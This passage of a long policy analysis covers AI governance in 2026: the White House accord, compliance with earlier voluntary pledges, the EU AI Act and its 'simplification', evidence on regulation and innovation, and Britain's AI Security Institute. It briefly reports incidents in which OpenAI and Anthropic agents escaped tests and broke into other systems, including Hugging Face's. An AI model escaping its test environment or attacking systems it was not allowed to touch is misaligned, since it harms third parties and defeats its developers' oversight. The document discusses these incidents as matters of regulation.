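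Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful test for such promises. A serious answer to who controls a system should include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system that somebody has used or tested. The accord has had dates since December but still has none of the other three.

### How companies kept their earlier promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to make eight promises, including to test models with outside help before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following year. Every signatory of the 2026 accord except xAI had made these earlier promises. In a September 2023 fact sheet, copied on the Longterm Wiki, the White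 House presented the promises as a stopgap, describing them as steps to take "now" while it moved "urgently on regulatory action".

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

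These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that never wrote about it would get a zero. Companies have a decent reason to stay silent about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account could help a thief. Several of the sixteen mostly use or adapt other companies' models, so some of the promises fit them poorly. The researchers also had to decide what vague promises required, and the companies might have decided differently. Still, the study establishes that two years after the pledge, an outsider could not tell whether most of the companies were keeping an important part of it.

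The Seoul pledge of May 2024 was more specific. The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four companies later joined the original sixteen, and by the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the pledge, so it accounts for at most nine frameworks, which is still a fair number given that it carried no penalty.

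The twelve frameworks themselves scored poorly, between 8 and 35 per cent, when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, or to specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

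The scores measure quality rather than compliance with the Seoul pledge, which didn't mention the 65 criteria, so a developer could keep the pledge and still score 20 per cent. But the missing pause points matter even under the pledge itself, because a company can't break its promise to stop if it hasn't said when it would stop.

Two cases show how little follows from a lapse, since bad press was the only consequence for either company. xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final one within three months and took about six. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later, after which sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

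On this record, the six signatories will probably form their teams and hire their auditors, because anyone can see whether they have. It is doubtful whether the auditors will investigate thoroughly or a board will delay a profitable model on their advice, because outsiders can't see these things, just as they can't see how model weights are protected. Neither study looked inside a company or could compare the signatories with similar companies that had made no pledges, so the effect of the pledges is still largely unknown.

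### "Super Intelligence" and other labels

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allows. The order does not apply to existing documents and cannot change a statute. Federal law still defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Trump's officials had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, but only Congress could enact that definition.

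Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than the best humans at almost everything, but federal usage now also covers simple programs, such as one that sorts an agency's post. This makes the stronger kind of system harder to discuss, because a campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence now appears, to a federal official, to want to ban all AI. The accord uses the new term in its title and "frontier models" in its text, and defines neither. The public seems unconvinced by the new term so far. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

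Press reports described the accord between Trump and the companies inconsistently. In the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) explained that the accord creates no legally binding rules, while *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described it as a voluntary accord "requiring" four layers of controls. A single report in The Tribune said that the document "mandates" the layers and that it is a voluntary commitment to self-regulation. After the December meeting, a Head Topics news summary, *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026), falsely called the measures "not merely voluntary but mandated". The Czech article *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) called the accord a "dohoda o regulaci", an agreement on regulation.

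Some of the confusion comes from how the accord is written. Each of its four layers begins with a command, such as "Implement" or "Empower", and the word "should" appears only in the sentence that introduces the list. If a reporter quotes the list without that sentence, the layers look like orders. The word "accord" also suggests a treaty, and a date such as December 31 looks like a legal deadline. A reader who knows only that the White House has set compliance deadlines for AI companies could easily conclude that Congress does not need to pass a law.

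## The European Union's AI Act and the dispute over "simplification"

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord are already legally required in Europe to do much of what the accord leaves voluntary. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of large models for breaking it. That summer the EU also amended the Act and postponed some of its other rules. The Commission calls the amendments "simplification", while many campaigners call them deregulation.

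Most of the Act has little to do with frontier developers. Its longest chapter covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and mainly binds the companies that sell or use AI for those purposes. A much shorter chapter on general-purpose models contains most of the duties that matter to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The duties on frontier models

The chapter has two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

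The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", and its threshold of 10^25 operations is now under review. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission can also place a model in this tier on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that a threshold misses small but dangerous models, therefore applies less to the AI Act.

Developers in the upper tier must notify the Commission, and Article 55 gives them four further duties:

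- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The duty to reduce risk goes further than California's SB 53, because a company could fully follow a weak safety framework and still break the European law. But companies don't need a licence to release a model, and Article 55 doesn't define how much risk is too much.

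### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to fill in that detail. Under its safety chapter, developers are to set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and to continue developing or releasing a model only if its risks stay within that level. In most cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

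*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). No major Chinese developer is on the list.

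Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that hasn't signed has to show that its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. The code therefore also affects Meta, which hasn't signed, because officials are likely to ask why any of its measures fall short of the code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

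Kaplan's complaint has some basis. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts. But Article 55 only requires evaluation, and the detailed requirement for outside evaluators comes from the code. If officials treat the code's contents as law, the voluntary code becomes harder to refuse. Still, Article 55 is so general that without a code, companies would have to guess what the Commission expects.

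### The first use of the Commission's powers

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, far above California's cap. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine developers for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

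OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So the reporting duty seems to have worked at least in part, even before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring it.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Commission sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies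 had received binding requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which of the incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which would leave them unable to report incidents they hadn't noticed.

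Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission now plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by the safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

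In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official interpreted the Act broadly. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That reading is hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption for testing ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and a developer does neither when its model escapes. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory.

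The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and reduce risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that for a model the Act covers, this duty runs over the model's whole life, including development before release. A failure to foresee an escape could then be a breach even though it happened in a test. How strong the argument is depends on what the developer did with the model:

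- If it was a version of a model already on sale, the developer already had the duty, and the exemption gives it little protection.
- If the developer released it only after the incident, it could argue that the Act didn't yet apply. The Commission could reply that the duty covers development too, and that the company had accepted this by signing the code.
- If staff used an unreleased model for everyday work, it may count as being in service. The Commission's guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields summarises them, treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.
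- If the developer built the model purely for scientific research and never used it for anything else, the case for an exemption is strongest.

Pistillo also compares the Act with European chemicals law, which is more lenient toward scientific research that is small in scale and takes place "under controlled conditions". By that standard, an experiment that reached the internet and broke into another company's systems would have a weak claim to exemption. The comparison is only an analogy, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

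### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the amendments on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The full title of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) describes the purpose as the "simplification of the implementation" of the AI rules. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026, and the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

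The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more expensive than expected. This is a good argument, because a company that has to prove its hiring software is accurate enough needs to know how regulators will measure accuracy.

The final text was stricter than the proposal in several respects. The Commission had wanted to turn companies' duty to teach their staff about AI into a task for governments, but Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version of the duty for companies. They also kept a registration requirement that the Commission wanted to delete, and added two new bans.

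| Provision | What changed | Simplification or deregulation? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | duties start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 | deregulation by postponement |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | duties start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | deregulation by postponement |
| Staff training in AI | companies must support it, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | deregulation by weakening |
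| Marking AI-generated content | four more months for systems already on sale | deregulation by postponement, though brief |
| Registering systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules | still required, with less information | mostly simplification |
| Machinery | moves to the law on machinery, which must gain similar requirements by August 2028 | simplification if the new requirements are as strict |
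| Codes of practice | the Commission loses its power to give a code general legal force | giving up a power to make rules |
| AI products built on the same company's model | the AI Office replaces national authorities as supervisor in most cases | neither; the duties stay and central enforcement grows |
| Sexual images of people without consent, and child abuse material | new bans on systems that produce them | new regulation |
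| Frontier model duties and fines | no change | neither |

A change counts as "simplification" if it keeps people equally protected with less effort from companies. The change to registration roughly meets that test. The postponement doesn't, because for sixteen months it leaves a rejected job applicant without protections the Act would have given. The regulation's preamble describes the amendments as leaving the level of protection intact, which is hard to defend for those sixteen months.

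The delay will also extend beyond 2027 for some products. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The amended Act applies this to the whole product line, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without complying. A later start date therefore creates more permanent exemptions and gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

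Critics are right that parts of the Omnibus are deregulation in the strict sense. More than a hundred civil society groups went further in November 2025 and called the wider digital package, which also covers data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That is too sweeping for the AI part as adopted, which adds new bans and strengthens the supervisor. When the Council of member states adopted the text, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said it would support innovation and legal certainty while still protecting fundamental values, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Her claim about legal certainty is debatable, since companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only weeks beforehand that they hadn't needed to.

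The Omnibus contains little that would stop other authorities from making rules, which is what the dispute is about in the United States. The 2024 Act had already done much of this by barring member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. Unlike the 2025 American moratorium, however, the Act replaced national rules with European duties.

The Omnibus hardly deregulated frontier developers. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models, but the EU left those duties in place. The Commission lost its power over codes, but this makes little practical difference because it had never used that power. The AI Office gained the power to inspect a company's European premises and seal its records when it investigates a product such as a chatbot built on the company's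 own model.

### Do binding rules cost innovation?

Supporters of simplification argue that Europe's rules hold back its technology companies. Much of their evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half over the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. That benefit doesn't include the value of privacy, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection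 Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that apps became less intrusive.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had itself removed many of the missing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The GDPR applied to Apple's store too, where the number of apps fell by roughly a tenth after the law took effect but had fallen by nearly as much before. Europe also accounted for less than 18 per cent of Play Store revenue, so a European law alone is unlikely to have eliminated a third of the apps.

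This is a serious problem for the estimate of how many apps the GDPR removed. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, since a purge of old apps doesn't stop anyone from launching a new one. But Google was also screening new apps more strictly. The study probably shows that the GDPR discouraged some developers, but not how many.

Research on investment has a clearer comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to the American figures, the number of European deals fell by about 18 per cent and the average amount raised per deal by about 40 per cent. They had only a few months of data from after that date, so they couldn't tell lost investment from delayed investment. An unrelated boom in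 American investment would also appear as a European decline in this comparison.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing provider to study data storage and computing, which are closer to AI. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms. That could slow companies that learn from data. But one aim of the GDPR was to make firms keep less personal data, so part of the reduction was intended.

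The best-designed study of regulation and innovation in general is about French labour law. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2021) used the fact that many French labour rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. A firm with 48 employees therefore has a reason to avoid inventing something that would make it grow. They found that the share of firms with patents was lower just below the threshold, and that firms there increased their innovation less when demand rose. Using an economic model fitted to these data, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by 5.4 per cent. The loss was in incremental inventions, with no comparable loss of radical ones. The estimate depends on the model, and patents miss a good deal of innovation, especially in software.

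### Evidence that rules can help

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to find better methods, and that the gains sometimes repay the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis and distinguish a weak version, in which rules prompt some kind of innovation, from a strong version, in which the regulated companies end up better off. Later research supports the weak version fairly well but is mixed on the strong one.

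Some of the best support for the weak version comes from Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre's (2016) study of the EU's carbon market, which makes large polluters pay for emissions. They compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones and found that the market increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent, without reducing their other patents. But a carbon price is an unusually good incentive, because a company saves money with every tonne it avoids emitting. The AI Act's duty to reduce risk might similarly encourage research on testing and security, but a developer gets no comparable reward for making a model safer than the Commission expects.

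Rules can also make customers and investors more confident. A hospital may buy a model sooner if it knows someone has checked the model, and a developer can plan better around one European law than around 27 national ones. There is less evidence for this than for the costs. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. That shows demand for rules, but not that people use AI more once rules are in place.

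### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

The results from privacy law apply poorly to the largest developers. Many apps in the Play Store earned little or nothing, so even a modest legal bill could make an app not worth keeping. OpenAI and Google won't abandon their models over a bill of that size. In a 2022 study of the GDPR's effect on company finances, Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that exposed companies' profits fell by about 8 per cent on average, but large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

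The French study fits the AI Act better because the law it examines also has a threshold. A company whose next model would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train has some reason to make it slightly smaller. The leading developers are far above the threshold and wouldn't give up their best models to avoid the upper tier. Any such effect would fall on the companies trying to catch up with them, including European ones.

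Statistical studies are also of little use for an industry of perhaps ten frontier companies. If one of them slows down, the cause could be a rule, a shortage of chips or a failed training run, and there are too few similar companies to tell which. Abiri's figures on how quickly Chinese developers caught up have the same limitation.

### What complying costs

Most published estimates of the AI Act's cost cover high-risk uses. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, together 5 to 9 per cent of its price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs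 for one high-risk system, enough to cut its profits by 40 per cent.

Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies replied that the think tank had misread the figures they produced for the Commission. The costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems, and they apply in full only to firms without suitable procedures. Much of the €400,000 was a one-off cost of setting up a quality management system, which many firms already have. The reply seems right about the €31 billion, but the smaller firm's bill is still plausible for a start-up that has no such system and wants to sell a medical or hiring product.

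None of these figures covers frontier models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added those later. A rough calculation can still show how the burden varies with company size.

A company just above the threshold of 10^25 operations would spend about €14 million on computing. This assumes that a chip costs €2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. At that speed, 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. The table compares such a company with a frontier developer and a small firm, using assumed compliance costs.

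| | Frontier developer | Company just above 10^25 | Small firm in the lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | €1 billion to train a model | €14 million of computing for a model | €5 million annual budget |
| Compliance work | 60 staff at €300,000 each, plus €12 million for outside tests and security | 10 staff at €150,000 each, plus €500,000 for outside tests | half a year of one person's time, plus legal advice |
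| Cost | €30 million | €2 million | €75,000 |
| Share | 3% | 14% | 1.5% |

The frontier developer's €30 million would be six times the small firm's entire budget, so a law that gave both the same duties would be indefensible. The AI Act avoids this by having two tiers. The company in the middle has the heaviest burden relative to its size, and more companies like it will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. Raising the threshold would help them, but the Commission would then have to identify any dangerous smaller models itself and place them in the upper tier.

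The cost to a frontier developer is probably below 3 per cent, because the leading companies already test and secure their models. Delay could cost much more. If a developer expects a new model to earn €12 billion in a year, a month's delay could cost it €1 billion, or about 33 times the compliance bill in the table. That is an upper limit, since some customers would buy a month later. The Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, and a company that tests its model during training may lose no time. A developer can also release a model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta released its new image-processing Llama models in the United States but withheld them from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, mainly over privacy. Most of the harm therefore fell on European users and businesses.

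## The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators and its delayed AI bill

Britain left the European Union before the AI Act existed, so its governments have been free to write their own rules for AI developers. Ministers from both main parties have said that the most powerful models will eventually need binding rules, but no government has introduced a bill. Britain has relied on existing regulators and on a state institute that tests models with their developers' consent. Its latest plan is to seek an international agreement before legislating.

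### The 2023 white paper

The policy dates from the March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government listed five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the data protection regulator with personal data. Ministers planned no new law or regulator. If the voluntary approach fell short, they expected to give regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles.

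Ministers described this as "cross-cutting, principles-based regulation", but the principles were soft law. A company had to follow one only where an existing law already required the same thing. Regulation in the core sense came from those existing laws, which covered areas such as discrimination, data and product safety.

In the white paper, the government also promised to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this preference through several governments. Theresa May's government called its approach "agile", and Boris Johnson's rebranded it as "pro-innovation". ChatGPT had come out four months before the white paper, and ministers thought it premature to make rules for the kind of model behind it.

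By the autumn Sunak was worried enough to say that developers should not be "marking their own homework", but he also asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. His science secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave MPs a more practical reason for waiting. She argued that a bill would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months, according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. She also rejected the claim that Britain had "no regulation", saying it had "multiple regulators". That was a fair answer about hospitals or banks that use AI, but her critics had asked about the developers of the most advanced models, and none of those regulators was responsible for supervising them.

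### The bill that did not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election that July, the new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but did not commit to a bill that session.

Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. One purpose of the bill was to turn companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing into legal duties, according to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025). In January 2025 the government told a Commons committee that it would "shortly" consult on its proposals, as the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records. A month later, anonymous Labour sources told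 the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Anonymous sources are weak evidence of motive, but Ritchie and colleagues also think fear of losing American investment may have played a part. Ministers then talked of a larger bill that would also cover copyright. By December 2025 there was still no bill, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

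Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with power to punish companies. According to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the main gap is that British law applies to AI mostly at the point of use, and no regulator can test a system before release or stop its release. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had also introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence, though such bills rarely pass without government support.

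Ministers committed to very little in their replies. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, officials were firmer in private and threatened to legislate if developers didn't let Britain see their new models. Such a threat can work without a law, but it weakens each year the government doesn't introduce a bill.

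### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most original part of Britain's policy. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of funding, and Sunak announced it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. Several companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before release.

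AISI's staff test whether a model will give dangerous help, measure its skills in areas such as hacking, and probe its safeguards. They share their findings with the developer and with ministers. The institute hired well from the leading laboratories, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised it for moving as fast as a start-up. But it is a research body inside a government department, and it can't require developers to submit models, set binding standards or delay a release. This is governance without regulation, because a public body checks the models but a developer faces no legal penalty if the results are bad.

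That arrangement has advantages. A developer can show AISI an embarrassing weakness without handing evidence to a body that might fine it. The institute can change its tests overnight, whereas a regulator might have to consult first. Its findings also inform British policy. In November 2026 its directors wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports.

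The drawback became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, and it had given similar American organisations access. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The government pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Later that month, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its next models, and Britain had no legal means of requiring them to.

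A Commons committee had suggested a modest remedy in May 2024. It asked the next government to name any developer that refused to submit a model, according to a statement carried by UK Parliament. This would need no statute and would put more pressure on developers than saying nothing, though not much on a company whose own government had told it to refuse.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on freedom of speech. Some observers saw the new name as a retreat from caution. Ritchie and colleagues think the institute's basic objectives stayed the same, and that the government may have wanted its language to match that of its allies. An adviser to Trump had said the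 term "AI safety" was "radioactive" in some conservative circles, where people associated it with policing opinions. The new name therefore mainly reassured Washington. It also suggests that the danger comes from enemies and criminals, while "safety" better covers the risk that a developer loses control of its own model.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and also told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre kept testing models for cyber and biological risks. After Trump's order on terminology it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham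 warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. This difference in funding affects what the two bodies can do more than their names do.

### The case for flexibility

Defenders of the British approach point out that sector regulators know their fields. The medicines regulator understands how misdiagnosis harms patients, and by 2022 it had published a plan for AI in medical devices. A new regulator covering every sector would have to learn medicine, insurance and policing at once. The law firm Brabners makes this point in *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). The data protection regulator told the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation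 Of AI*.

This is a good argument for leaving hospitals to the medicines regulator, but it doesn't cover everything a model can do. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model. The medicines regulator can check the tool, and the data regulator can check how it handles patients' records. Neither supervises how the developer trains the underlying model, protects it from theft, or prevents it from escaping during a test. The hospital can't retrain the model, so placing a duty on the hospital won't fix a fault that only the developer can correct. Ministers admitted in the white paper that some risks fall "in the gaps between" regulators. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none is dedicated to it.

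Britain's other laws also regulate both products and their uses. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the manufacturer must build a safe aircraft, the airline must maintain it and the pilot must fly it competently. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* defends the sector approach but accepts that a narrow frontier bill could fill a gap in it, provided ministers also strengthen the existing regulators.

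The second argument is that statutes go out of date quickly. Donelan was right that a bill begun in late 2023 would have missed the next generation of models, but it would have been in time for every generation since 2025. A law can also set a broad duty and leave the details to a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues propose three such duties for frontier developers: not to impose intolerable risks on society, to protect models from theft, and to give regulators, business customers and users the information they need. An independent regulator would enforce them. AISI would advise the regulator but stay separate from it, so that developers could still speak frankly to AISI.

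They also suggest ways to keep the law's scope current, such as covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model at the time. If the largest took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise without a vote in Parliament. But if training computation grows fourfold each year, the rate that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a model that was the largest when it was trained would fall outside the law after about 20 months, however dangerous it still was. The regulator would therefore need the power to keep particular models covered.

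### Losing access

The third argument has become the government's main one. On December 6, 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to compel testing because Britain might lose access to frontier models, which come mainly from the United States and China. He said in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that a country with rules and "no one to regulate" is as badly off as one with all the companies and no rules. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer loses less by leaving. A British law would also do little to stop a model in the United States from attacking computers in Britain.

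A British law would give companies a reason to leave only if it required something they don't already do elsewhere. A duty to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents would add little to what California and the EU require, and OpenAI seems unlikely to abandon British customers over it. Compulsory testing by a government institute before release would be a larger demand, because neither California nor the EU requires it. Reynolds's objection is much stronger against compulsory testing than against reporting duties, but it has served as a reason to have neither.

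He also treated two kinds of access as one. British businesses and hospitals can buy frontier models, while AISI can examine some of them early. That early access is a privilege, and the former cabinet minister Darren Jones thinks it partly explains why Britain stays aligned with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Britain declined to legislate to protect that privilege, but lost some of it anyway. In June the American government had also cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models for reasons unrelated to British law. These events show that declining to legislate doesn't reliably secure access, though a bill might still have made matters worse.

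Britain does have at least one major AI developer to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google could move some of the work abroad, but moving hundreds of specialists is much harder than withdrawing a product from Britain.

### Light-touch supervision of banks

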